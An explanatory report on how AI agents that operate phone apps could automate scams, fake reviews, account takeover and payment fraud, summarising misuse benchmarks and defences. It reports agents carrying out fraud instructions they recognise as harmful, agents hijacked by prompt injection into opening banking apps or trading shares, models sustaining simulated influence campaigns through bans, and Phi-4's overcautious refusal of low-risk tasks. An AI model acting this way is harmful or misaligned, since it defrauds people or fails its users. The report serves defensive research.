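# Fraud automated by agents that operate phone apps: what is possible and what defences exist

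## What is a phone-interface agent, and what kinds of fraud could it automate?

A phone-interface agent is an AI system that operates phone apps as a person would, by viewing the screen and tapping, typing and scrolling. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "book a ride to the airport", and it works through the app's menus and buttons until it finishes or gets stuck. Phone makers offer such agents as assistants, and research groups publish their own. These agents could also help fraudsters, because much fraud consists of ordinary app use, such as sending messages, posting reviews and filling in payment forms. How much they would help depends on the type of fraud, since operating apps is seldom all that a fraud requires.

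Phone-interface agents are new as a consumer product. Google launched screen automation in its Gemini assistant in March 2026 with support for six apps. By 12 November, the list that Google's servers send to ordinary phones contained 114 apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*).

### The loop

Take the taxi. The agent captures an image of the screen. An AI model receives that image along with the user's instruction and a record of the last few actions, and it returns one next action, say opening the ride app. A separate piece of software carries the action out on the phone. The screen changes, the agent captures it again, and the model chooses again: tap the destination box, type the name of the airport, pick the right suggestion, read off the fares. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a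 study of misuse on real phones, write a single step as

*aₜ = π(p, xₜ, g, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)*

Here *xₜ* is the current screenshot, *g* is the user's goal, *p* is the standing instructions that list the permitted actions, and the remaining terms are the last *k* actions. The model, *π*, uses these to choose the next action, *aₜ*. The loop stops when the model outputs a "finished" action with a short message explaining why. No term in the formula is specific to a particular app, and this generality is the main difference between an agent and older automation.

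The reviewer Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tried almost exactly this errand, asking Gemini to find Uber rides to the airport and check whether the prices were unusually high. The agent went through the screens Singh would have used by hand, then reported the fares for each type of car and said that no surge pricing applied. It stops at the checkout page and leaves the user to make the final payment.

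Agents read a screen in two ways, and many combine them. They can recognise text and icons in an image of the screen, much as a person does, or fetch the phone's own description of the screen, a structured list that names each button and text field. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how nine phone agents work and found both methods in use. They also describe how, after each action, the model compares the new screen with the expected result and tries something else if the two don't match.

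That second look matters because individual steps can fail in simple ways. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) examined 105 failed runs of a simple agent. In 31 of them the agent had misread the screen or aimed at the wrong element, in 20 it had kept repeating the same useless action, and in 9 the text it tried to type had not been entered properly. They divided the work among five cooperating models and had the system read typed text back from the phone. With further changes, the finished system completed an average of 98.0% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, using task details that were not used in development. The human baseline on that test is 80%, and by November 2026 its public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%. The scores are good evidence that agents can navigate a phone, but the test uses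 apps such as calendars, maps, contact lists and expense trackers, so it doesn't show whether agents can get past a bank's checks.

### How an agent gets control of a phone

A phone normally isolates its apps from one another, so one app can't press another's buttons. An agent needs an exception to this rule. Wu and colleagues group the agents they studied by which exception they use.

An agent installed as an ordinary app usually depends on an Android accessibility service, which the phone's owner has to switch on. These services were built for disabled users and let one app read and operate the screens of others. Research agents tend to use Android's developer connection instead, which was made for testing apps and lets a computer send taps and text to the phone and receive its screen contents. This suits somebody who has the phone in hand and has enabled the developer settings.

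The newest arrangement is a permission built into the operating system. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, only an assistant that the manufacturer installed on the phone can hold this permission, and the system asks the owner for consent the first time the assistant tries to use each app. The app then runs in the background on a virtual screen, and the assistant captures images of that screen and sends it taps, swipes and text. One session can cover up to six apps, and the owner can take over at any time.

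The taxi app's developer does not have to do anything for screen automation to work. This makes it easier for an assistant to work with many apps, but agents may also operate an app without its developer having invited them. Google limits its own agent to a list of approved apps. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) also describes an alternative that Google offers, in which developers write specific functions that an assistant may call, such as a photo search, and so decide what it can request.

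iPhones lean the other way. In iOS 27, as MacRumors describes it, Apple's assistant Siri acts inside other companies' apps only where those companies have added support, and developer material from Apple notes that one app has no interface for calling another's functions directly. This is probably one reason why most public research on phone-interface agents concerns Android.

### Scripts, click farms and the pull of the phone

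Programmers were automating taps on phone apps long before AI agents existed. They test apps with scripts, which are fixed lists of steps such as "press this button, then type in that field". A script can't interpret the screen, so it fails when the screen is not as expected. *From Manual Android Tests to Automated and Platform Independent Test Scripts* (2016) found that existing tools for recording steps on one phone and replaying them tended to produce scripts that broke on other devices. *Scripted GUI Testing of Android Apps* (2017) found that about 60% of the changes developers made to such scripts were repairs forced by changes in the app's interface. Those developers knew the plans for the apps they were scripting, but a fraudster who scripts somebody else's app gets no warning of a redesign.

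Fraudsters have dealt with this by keeping the task very simple or by hiring people. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) described Chinese operations with hundreds or thousands of phones on shelves, plugged in and programmed to search for an app, click on it and download it repeatedly, so that it climbed the store's rankings. In such a phone farm, many phones run together to imitate many separate users. The World of Chinese reported on other click farms where unskilled workers installed and removed apps by hand on banks of phones, partly because Apple worked to keep out simulated iPhones running on computers. Each download was tied to a real user identity, which made the practice harder to police than clicks generated by software. Schneier on Security's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* (2025) describes a start-up with more than 1,000 phones and at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts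 promoting products. Generating a persona is a different task from operating a phone's screen, but one operation can easily do both.

For such a business, an agent would cope with a moved button as a worker does, but its running cost would be closer to that of a script. The fastest agents that Sun and colleagues timed also took less time per task than a person did, so speed need not be an obstacle.

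Web browsers are easier to automate than phones, but one reason to automate fraud on phones is that some of the most useful functions exist only in apps. Sun and colleagues note that the web version of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, lacks direct messaging and any way to take part in live streams, and that ordinary accounts on the social network RedNote cannot send direct messages from the web. Someone who wants to message strangers on these platforms therefore has to use a phone or something that passes for one.

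The other attraction is that the app's operator sees fewer signs of automation. Websites have had years to develop bot detection, the methods a service uses to judge whether software or a person is operating an account. Much of it relies on traces left by automated browsers. A native app doesn't run in a browser, so an agent that operates it through touches on the screen doesn't leave those traces. Sun and colleagues therefore consider automation on phones substantially harder to detect, though an app can still use other evidence, including how somebody handles the device.

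### Four frauds and what they need

In a **scam**, the fraudster deceives people into handing over money or information themselves. Sun and colleagues' examples, drawn from official Chinese enforcement cases and reports in authoritative media, include impersonating customer service or the authorities, running romance and investment schemes, and luring people to a channel outside the app. On screen, these scams look like someone sending a message or posting contact details. An agent can find people to write to and keep the conversation going, but it still needs accounts to write from, a victim who believes the story, and a way to receive the money.

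Supplying fake accounts is an industry of its own. Most platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and University of Cambridge researchers tracking this trade describe markets that openly sell the confirmation messages for hundreds of sites. When police broke up one network in October 2025, they seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards, according to CyberScoop. Europol said the service had let criminals open fake accounts while hiding their identities and locations. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) put the number of victims at more than 3,000. None of this depended on an AI agent, and a scammer with an agent would need much the same supplies.

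**Fake reviews and traffic** cover invented ratings, bought likes and views, and mass complaints against a competitor. They are hard to stop because no single action, such as posting a five-star review, looks wrong by itself. Sun and colleagues say the offence comes from the intent and the scale. The fraudster needs many accounts that seem unrelated, and sometimes a purchase behind each review, but doesn't have to persuade a victim. Repetitive tapping makes up a larger share of the work than in the other three frauds, so in theory automation would help most here.

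**Account takeover** means gaining control of another person's account and using it without permission. Logging in is easy for anyone who has the password and, often, a one-time code sent to the owner. These are hard to get, and an agent on the fraudster's own phone has no special way to obtain either. Fraudsters usually take over an account to do something else, such as empty its balance or message the victim's friends under a name they trust.

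**Payment fraud** here means a payment that the account holder did not authorise, whether made with stolen card details or from the victim's own banking app. In a scam, by contrast, the victim is persuaded to make the transfer, so the bank treats it as authorised. To commit payment fraud, the fraudster needs the card details or access to the account, a way to pass whatever approval step the bank requires, and a destination for the money or goods that can't be traced directly to them.

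### Three routes, and who could step in

Whose phone the agent runs on changes what the fraudster must supply, and it changes who has a chance to interfere.

**The fraudster's own phones.** The fraudster buys the phones, opens the accounts and tells the agent what to do. Whether anyone else can intervene depends heavily on the model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers receives the request and the screenshots, and can decline. Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide to its screen-control tool, describes a safety system that can class each proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, no company can decline the request. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction in their threat model, where the user of a hosted model controls only the request,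 while the user of an open-weight model controls the instructions, the model and its output. The phone's operating system is also little obstacle, because the fraudster owns the phone and grants the permissions. The remaining chances to stop the fraud lie with the platform that hosts the accounts, the sellers of phone numbers, the bank that receives the money and, in a scam, the person reading the message.

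**Malware on a victim's phone.** A malicious app can read and operate other apps, typically once the owner has been persuaded to turn on its accessibility service. This removes the main obstacle to account takeover and payment fraud, because the victim may already be signed in on a phone the bank recognises, and one-time codes may arrive on that phone. The fraudster no longer needs many phones or fake accounts, but does need to get the malware installed. This gives the app store, the operating system's maker and the phone's owner a chance to stop the fraud, which they lack when fraudsters use their own devices. The bank can still challenge the payment. A model company can intervene only if the malware sends screenshots to a model the company hosts.

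**A victim's own agent that has been misled.** The victim gives their own legitimate assistant an innocent task. While doing it, the assistant encounters a prompt injection, which is text or images that a fraudster has placed where an agent will read them, so that it takes them for instructions. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google's help page for its own agent, warns that such an instruction could make the agent place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages. Wu and colleagues consider a second method, in which a harmless-looking app on the victim's phone interferes with what the agent sees and presses.

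Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests does little here, because the user's request was legitimate. The agent's maker can limit which apps it may open and require the user's approval for risky steps, and Gemini may hand back control for passwords, sign-ins and final payments. The app's operator can remove any planted text it finds, and the operating system can restrict what one app may draw over another. On its help page, Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection, but the product's appeal is that users can stop looking at the phone. Google also holds users responsible for what the agent does, including purchases they did not expect.

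## Which frauds can current agents complete, and which are easiest?

An agent on a fraudster's own phone can already do the on-screen work of many scams. In the only test that compares different kinds of abuse, agents carried out scam tasks more reliably than they manipulated reviews or filed mass complaints. Researchers have barely tested agents on account takeover or payment fraud. Most of the evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Sun and colleagues at Fudan University, who describe it as the first to examine this threat on real phones with commercial apps.

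### How the Fudan study worked

The researchers counted an instruction as misuse only if carrying it out would break one of six laws and administrative regulations. They drew 144 tasks from 34 published sources on real violations. Case reports rarely record the exact words somebody posted or the app they used. The researchers first asked a language model to fill in this missing content, but it refused so often that 71 of 100 outputs were useless, so they did it by hand. They then had a model adapt the tasks to the functions of 27 everyday apps, checked the 2,400 results by hand and kept 1,381 instructions. All are in plain language, with no special wording meant to trick a model out of refusing.

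Much of this material is unrelated to fraud, and the largest of the six categories is harassment and abuse. Two other categories are relevant. "Online fraud and scams" covers the kinds of scams described earlier, as well as loan scams and lures to phishing links. "Unfair competition" includes fake positive and negative reviews and mass reporting of a rival, but also piracy and copying other people's posts.

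Sun and colleagues ran three tests, each closer to real use than the one before. In the first, the model saw a phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 instructions, and chose a single action. This measures the refusal rate, the share of harmful tasks an agent declines, but it can't show whether the agent would have made any progress on them.

For the recorded-path test, the researchers carried out 144 tasks themselves, saving the screen and the correct action at each step. They then showed an agent the saved screens in order and asked for the next action each time. An agent passed only if all its actions matched the recording.

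The most realistic test used a physical phone and live apps. The researchers picked 50 of the 144 tasks at random and gave each of five agents up to 30 steps per task. A human reviewer approved every action before the phone executed it. When the next tap would have sent a message or published a comment, the reviewer noted the tap and withheld it. In repetitive tasks, such as commenting under many posts, the reviewer reset the screen by hand so the agent could move to the next target. Two relevant actions were enough for success in these tasks. Afterwards, a person compared the record of each run with a written description of the finished task. The completion rate is the share of tasks that passed.

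### What the agents completed on a real phone

Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the harmful tasks. The fifth, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 6%. Sun and colleagues' results follow, with a dash where they did not run a model on the phone.

| Model | Model type | Completed on phone | Refused on phone | Completed on recorded paths | Refused from home screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
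| AutoGLM-Phone | open-weight | 96% | 0% | 29.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 86% | 14% | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | closed | 78% | 20% | 27.1% | 7.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | open-weight | 78% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | closed | 6% | 76% | 6.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | open-weight | – | – | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | – | – | 34.0% | 21.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | open-weight | – | – | 33.3% | 0% |

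The five agents completed an average of 68.8% of the tasks on the phone, but that average isn't typical of any of them. GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because it refused 38 of the 50 tasks. It completed 3 and failed at the other 9. GUI-Owl refused none but failed at 11 because it lacked the skill to complete them. Small gaps between agents mean little with only 50 tasks, and the eight-point gap between Gemini and Seed is a difference of four tasks.

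These tasks do not seem to have been technically hard. Sun and colleagues also ran several of the models on AndroidWorld, where AutoGLM completed 68.1% of the ordinary phone tasks and GUI-Owl 61.2%. Both did better on the harmful tasks. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different apps and scoring, but it suggests that much of this misuse is easier for an agent than keeping a calendar or an expense tracker.

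All three hosted models on the phone refused more often there than from the home screen. Some agents accept an instruction, open the app and stop only when they have to write the harmful text, so testing only a model's first reply will miss some refusals.

GPT-5.4 has a high refusal rate, but it can still comply with a fraudulent request. In a separate case study, it searched for posts about concerts and wrote fraudulent ticket offers beneath them. It then used a target's profile and earlier posts to write a scam message for that person. The instruction was about advertising tickets, and on screen the task looks much like ordinary marketing.

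### Why the recorded-path scores are lower

AutoGLM completed 96% of tasks on a live phone and 29.9% on recorded paths. Most of the gap comes from how the tasks were scored. Apps usually offer several ways to do the same thing, such as reaching a person's profile through the search box or by tapping their name under a post. Either route counts on a live phone, but on a recorded path only the researchers' route counts, apart from a few alternative buttons that they marked as equally correct.

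The rule also becomes harsher as tasks get longer. In simplified form, if an agent matches the recording with probability *q* at each step, and the steps are independent, it passes a task of *T* steps with probability

*P(pass) = qᵀ*

In a hypothetical example (not from the study), an agent that matches the reference action at 90% of steps would pass 59% of five-step tasks but only 21% of fifteen-step tasks. Some mismatches would be mistakes, but others would be valid taps on a different route.

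Sun and colleagues checked this directly by comparing five agents' attempts at the same 50 tasks under both tests. In 113 of the 250 agent-task pairs, the agent completed the task on the phone but failed it on the recorded path without refusing. In 89.6% of pairs, the agent refused in both tests or in neither. They conclude that the recorded-path score is a cautious lower bound on what an agent can do, which seems right for the overall level of ability.

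The test on recorded paths is a less reliable guide to which agent is better. AutoGLM had the best score on the phone, but GUI-Owl and Gemini both beat it across the 144 recorded paths. The two tests gave different outcomes in 141 of the 250 pairs. The comparison between types of fraud also deserves some caution, because its completion rates come from recorded paths.

### Scams came easier than reviews and reports

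Almost every agent had its highest completion rate, of the six categories, on fraud and scams. GUI-Owl completed 68.0% of these tasks, Qwen 60.0%, Gemini 52.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.0% and Seed 46.0%. Most agents had their lowest rate on unfair competition (manipulating reviews and rankings), where AutoGLM completed 13.9% of tasks and Seed 8.3%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by what the tasks involve. Many of the scam tasks consist of writing ordinary messages and posts, which agents do well. Reporting a user means finding the right menu, choosing a reason and filling in a form. Placing an order to be able to review the product takes even longer.

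Research on harmless tasks supports that explanation. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested 19 phone agents on 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 Chinese and English apps, and performance dropped sharply in longer workflows. Because agents also struggle with long harmless tasks, there is no need to assume that models are especially reluctant to fake a review.

Some agents also rarely refuse fraud instructions. Starting from the home screen, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment instructions but only 1.4% of fraud instructions, and Seed refused 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 refused far more of both, at 51.3% and 41.7%. The insult or threat is visible in a harassment instruction, whereas a scam instruction may ask only for a message with certain contents. Models often carry out such scam instructions even though they would call them harmful if asked to judge them.

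The same weakness appears in agents that work through software tools instead of phone apps. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of the requests in AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests for such agents, but 75% of those involving fraud, where the wording resembled normal professional work.

Sun and colleagues do not say how many tasks each category score is based on. They write that fraud makes up 11.5% of the 144 original tasks, or about 17, and unfair competition 15.8%, or about 23. Those counts can't produce the published scores, since no whole number of successes out of 17 comes to 46.0%. The scores would fit 50 fraud tasks and 36 unfair-competition tasks, in which case Seed completed 23 of 50 and 3 of 36. Under either set of counts, the gap between Seed's two scores is too wide to be plausibly due to chance, but small differences between agents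 within a category could easily be chance.

The more serious doubt is whether the gap would be as wide on a real phone. The marking penalises an agent for leaving the recorded route even when it makes no mistake, and longer tasks such as reporting and ordering give it more chances to do so than messaging does. AutoGLM's results also suggest a narrower gap. It failed only two of 50 tasks drawn at random from the 144. Such a draw should include around 8 to 13 unfair-competition tasks, so AutoGLM must have completed most of them, unless the draw was very unusual. Review manipulation and mass reporting are therefore probably harder than scam messages for most agents, but still possible for the best one.

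### An earlier test on simulated phones

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 tasks in 13 apps on Android emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. It tests mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also GPT-5.

Their design distinguishes caution from incompetence, which a single completion rate can't do. They wrote 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk everyday tasks, and the same instruction can appear in both groups. For example, an agent asked to share a photo from the phone should do so if the photo is harmless, but should refuse or ask the owner first if it shows credit card details. The model Phi-4 refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, among the better results, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk ones and completed only 3% of them, so it is safe mainly because it does very little.

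GPT-4o completed more of the low-risk tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (82% against 73%) but refused fewer of the high-risk ones (31% against 64%). GPT-4o completed 60% of the high-risk tasks. GPT-5 best balanced completing low-risk tasks with refusing high-risk ones, but no agent refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. M3A, an agent with extra steps for checking its own progress, completed nearly 80% of both groups.

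These refusal rates are higher than most of those from Fudan, but the test conditions favoured higher rates. Lee and colleagues counted a request for the user's consent as a refusal, and in the main test they told most agents to think about safety before acting. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4o refused 36% of high-risk tasks with that instruction and 6% with a basic one. Many of the tasks also concern harm to the phone's owner, biased decisions or offensive content. MobileSafetyBench therefore supports the general finding that agents often carry out risky instructions, but it doesn't show whether a scam is easier than a fake review.

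### Account takeover and payment fraud

The Fudan study did not include account takeover as a category. Some of its scam tasks could lead to it, since a phishing link may collect somebody's password. But the test stops once the agent has prepared the lure, so it does not show whether the agent can get into an account.

Lee and colleagues provide limited evidence. Some of their agents mishandled private information such as a Google authentication code. In 50 further tasks, a message or social media post on the phone contained a prompt injection. GPT-4o withstood 3 of the 50 attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro withstood 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 15. Misled agents opened a banking app, started share trades or tried to change the device's password. In every case the agent was the victim's own and ran on a model that its maker has since replaced.

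When fraud uses malware, stealing login details doesn't depend on an agent's skill. IT之家's *新型安卓恶意木马RatHat现身，引入AI识别能力* (2026) describes malware that collects passwords through fake screens placed in front of financial apps, and uses an AI model to help the attacker navigate the phone. The article is evidence of what criminals build, but it gives no completion rate.

Payment fraud has been tested almost as little. About 78% of the 1,381 Fudan instructions are for social and video apps. Only one is for the payment app Alipay, and none are for a bank's app. In separate shopping runs, Sun and colleagues saw three commercial models press the payment button, and the money left the account. But the test account allowed payment without a password, so these runs did not show whether an agent could get past an approval step.

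So there is no good basis for ranking these two frauds against the others. For an agent on the fraudster's own phone, they are probably harder than scams and reviews, because lacking the password or code is a bigger obstacle than navigating menus. On a victim's phone, where the accounts may already be open, the order could be quite different.

### Time and cost

Sun and colleagues also timed the agents, and did the 50 phone tasks by hand for comparison.

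| Model | Average time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.1 s | negligible (run locally) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 58.2 s | negligible (run locally) |
| Human | 78.0 s | – |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 88.8 s | negligible (run locally) |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 204.0 s | $0.121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228.9 s | $0.211 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 271.8 s | $0.0375 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319.5 s | $0.215 |
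| Qwen3.5-Plus | 508.2 s | $0.0141 |

UI-TARS was the fastest agent, but its speed is weak evidence that it can commit fraud quickly, because there is no completion rate for it on the phone and it finished only 30.2% of ordinary tasks on AndroidWorld. GUI-Owl is a better example of a fast and capable agent, since it was faster than the researchers and completed 78% of the harmful tasks. The average times cover all tasks, so they presumably include runs that an agent abandoned early. Completed tasks may therefore take longer than the averages in the table.

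The costs that Sun and colleagues describe as averages look more like the cost of a run that uses all thirty steps allowed, because each is about thirty times the model's cost per step. They also exclude phones, accounts and phone numbers.

The researchers conclude from task completion, speed and cost that small open-weight agents "may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale". Their speed limit is lenient, allowing agents up to four times the average human time because nobody has to watch them work. The conclusion is reasonable for operating the phone, but whether it holds for a whole fraud depends on what happens after the agent has finished using the phone.

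### From a completed task to a successful fraud

Leaving out the final tap barely weakens the Fudan test as a measure of ability, because an agent that has found the right person, opened the chat and typed the message can surely press "send". But the platform never received most of the harmful content, so it had no chance to delete the message or to slow down or ban the account. Nobody received the message and decided whether to believe it, either.

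Repetition was also largely untested, although fake traffic and mass reporting depend on it and platforms limit accounts in response to it. A test that stops at two comments or two reports shows that the agent can find a second target, but not how long an account would last.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the closest thing to a test that includes platform defences. Anthropic asked models to run a political influence campaign over several weeks on simulated social media platforms, where they could create accounts, post and track results. The simulation banned accounts and limited how fast they could post, to see whether a model would adapt. At the hardest level, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. Opus 5, also with reduced safety training, scored 23.5 and 26.0. The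 released versions, with full safety training, refused to take part.

A model that keeps a campaign going through simulated bans could probably do something similar for fake reviews. But Anthropic simulated the platforms' countermeasures, and the models used purpose-built tools rather than a phone's screen. Claude also simulated the people the models tried to influence. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because success against simulated targets may not carry over to a real audience.

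The largest unknown for scams is how victims will respond. A victim may ask questions, call the real company or ignore the message, and many schemes depend on a conversation that lasts for weeks. A fake review doesn't need a victim to respond, but it does have to get past the platform's checks. Scams are the easiest fraud for an agent to complete on screen, but they may be harder to profit from than fake reviews.

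### Models released since June 2026

The models in the Fudan results now have successors, and most of the newer evidence comes from other settings. Developers now test ordinary phone skills under realistic conditions. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), for instance, introduces a test with 409 everyday tasks in 104 apps, on live phones with real accounts. The test measures whether an agent can do what people ask, not whether it will refuse to commit fraud.

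Anthropic tested its models on 112 malicious tasks in which a model could operate a computer through its screen or by typed commands. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and "scaled abuse". Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 each refused 85.71%, and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%. These rates are far higher than the 21.9% of Fudan instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. Better training may explain part of the difference, but part is surely due to the tasks, since many of the Fudan requests look like ordinary app use. These figures are therefore no reason to expect 90% refusals on fake reviews.

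Newer models do not always refuse more, either. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, refused a smaller share of malicious coding and computer-use requests than any other model compared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

The gap between general models and specialised screen agents seems to have lasted. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on everyday hazards, none of which was fraud. When the user's instruction stated the hazard outright, the general models took the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases, while two open-weight agents built for operating computers did so in 71.6% and 50.7%. The lowest scores also need careful interpretation here. At its high-effort setting, GPT-6.1 almost never took the harmful action, but in 93% of one set of runs it looped until it reached the step limit.

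Open-weight models can still refuse harmful requests. *Regret Dominates Surprise* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a refusal rate of 95.5% on AgentHarm, while five other models had rates under 7%. The agents that refused nothing in the Fudan study had been further trained to operate screens, and Sun and colleagues suspect that this training removed some of the caution their underlying models had learned.

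A demonstration in September 2026 went further than any of these tests. *Après ces apps vérolées, l'IA agentique devient une menace pour votre smartphone* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the security company Zimperium had AI agents carry out an entire attack on a mobile app, up to large-scale fraud, from a request in everyday language. Zimperium sells protection for mobile apps, and one demonstration can't show how often such an attack would work.

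## What can the companies that supply models and agents prevent?

A company that hosts a model can stop much of the misuse that reaches its servers, but the cheapest method also flags many innocent requests. The maker of an open-weight model cannot intervene when a fraudster runs it on their own computer. Hosted models could refuse far more than they do now, because agents often carry out tasks that they can identify as harmful.

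### Agents recognise more harm than they refuse

Sun and colleagues took the 144 misuse tasks from their recorded-path test and changed only the user's message. Instead of telling the model to do the task, they asked it whether the task was harmful and why. They added 144 benign tasks from a general benchmark for smartphone agents so that a model couldn't score well by calling everything harmful.

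| Model | Misuse tasks recognised | Benign tasks judged harmless | Misuse tasks refused on recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 96.5% | 91.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 82.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 100% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 100% | 0% |

GUI-Owl recognised 68.8% of the misuse tasks and flagged no benign ones. It refused none of the same misuse tasks when given them as instructions. The researchers also graded the models' reasons for their correct answers from 0 to 5 against explanations written in advance. GUI-Owl averaged 3.8 and Qwen 4.2, so the models were not just guessing.

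The table probably overstates the gap for GPT-5.4. The recorded-path test ends at an agent's first wrong action, which may come before the step at which the agent would have refused. On a live phone, GPT-5.4 refused 76% of tasks. AutoGLM and GUI-Owl refused none in either test, so the gap is real for them.

Asking a model whether a task is harmful also hints that it might be. Seed labelled 15.3% of the benign tasks harmful, which suggests that some of its success came from a general tendency to label tasks harmful.

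### A possible cause inside the models

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record how active each of its neurons (internal units) is while it runs. Sun and colleagues gave the models 1,500 harmful and harmless questions in plain text and picked out the neurons that were much more active on the harmful ones. GUI-Owl had 4,069 of these. They then recorded the same neurons while the model judged a misuse task, carried out that task, and carried out a benign task, with the same screenshot and standing instructions each time.

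When the model carried out a misuse task, the neurons were much less active than when it judged one, and their activity moved towards the level seen with benign tasks. Sun and colleagues think the models' later training in operating screens may be partly responsible, since earlier research found that even harmless extra training can weaken refusals. Models also learn to refuse mainly through training on questions and answers, and what they learn may not carry over to tapping and typing.

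This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, and outsiders can't make the same recordings inside GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The experiment also lacks recordings of the neurons while a model judges a benign task, so it can't rule out that the word "harmful" in the question is enough to raise their activity. As described below, artificially raising their activity makes the models refuse more. That shows the neurons can influence refusals, but it doesn't prove that their low activity is why agents comply.

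### Four defences and what they cost

**A separate check of the request.** Before the agent starts, another model decides whether the user's request is harmful. It reads the request without the screenshot or the agent's instructions. A very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, missed none of the 144 misuse tasks and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the benign ones. The much larger GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the misuse tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the benign ones. Zero misses in 144 tasks is a strong result, but it is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%.

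Sun and colleagues consider this the best of their defences for cost, performance and ease of use. However, they tested it less like a real product than the others. They measured only how well it sorted requests, whereas for the other defences they measured what agents went on to do. The requests in their tests also state the harmful content, which a real fraudster has no reason to do.

The provider can add a **safety reminder** to the agent's standing instructions, a sentence or two telling it to refuse unsafe requests. This takes almost no effort. It helped the two large models a little but produced no refusals from the three small ones.

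In self-review, the model produces its output, then considers whether it is harmful and refuses if so. Most models refused much more often with self-review, but tasks took at least two and a half times as long.

| Model | Refused, no defence | Refused with reminder | Refused with self-review | Time per task with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 8.3% | 27.8% | 95.1% | 2.7 times as long |
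| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.8% | 14.6% | 88.2% | 2.7 times |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% | 3.5 times |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 2.5 times |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.5 times |

With self-review, Seed's completion rate on the misuse tasks fell from 27.1% to 1.4%, and GUI-Owl's from 48.6% to 8.3%. Sun and colleagues write that neither the reminder nor self-review substantially raised refusals in small open-weight models, but their results for GUI-Owl and UI-TARS look better than that, and the description fits only AutoGLM. AutoGLM gained few refusals and also had the largest drop in completion of ordinary AndroidWorld tasks, from 68.1% to 59.5%.

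**Adjusting internal activations.** The provider raises the activity of the neurons described above just before the model chooses its first action. Across the strengths tested, GUI-Owl refused between 62.5% and 65.3% of the misuse tasks and completed at most 6.9%. UI-TARS refused between 57.1% and 63.6% and completed at most 8.4%. Tasks took 9.8% longer for GUI-Owl and 5.7% longer for UI-TARS. Both models did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, and GUI-Owl's score fell from 61.2% to between 57.4% and 59.7%.

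For these two models, that is a better trade-off than self-review. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers or a developer working on its own model.

The reminder, self-review and activation adjustment probably hinder honest users more than the measurements suggest. The everyday tasks in AndroidWorld hardly resemble fraud, so they can't show how often an agent with these defences would refuse legitimate requests that do, such as posting an honest bad review or messaging fifty customers about a cancelled event.

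### Most alarms would be false

A false-positive rate of 11.1% may sound tolerable, but it becomes a serious problem when misuse is rare. Nobody has published the share of requests to phone-interface agents that are fraudulent, so assume that it is 1 in 1,000. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are then misuse and 99,900 are legitimate. If the small checker performs as it did in the test, it catches all 100, and it also flags

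*99,900 × 0.111 ≈ 11,089*

legitimate requests. The share of its flags that are correct is

*100 / (100 + 11,089) ≈ 0.9%*

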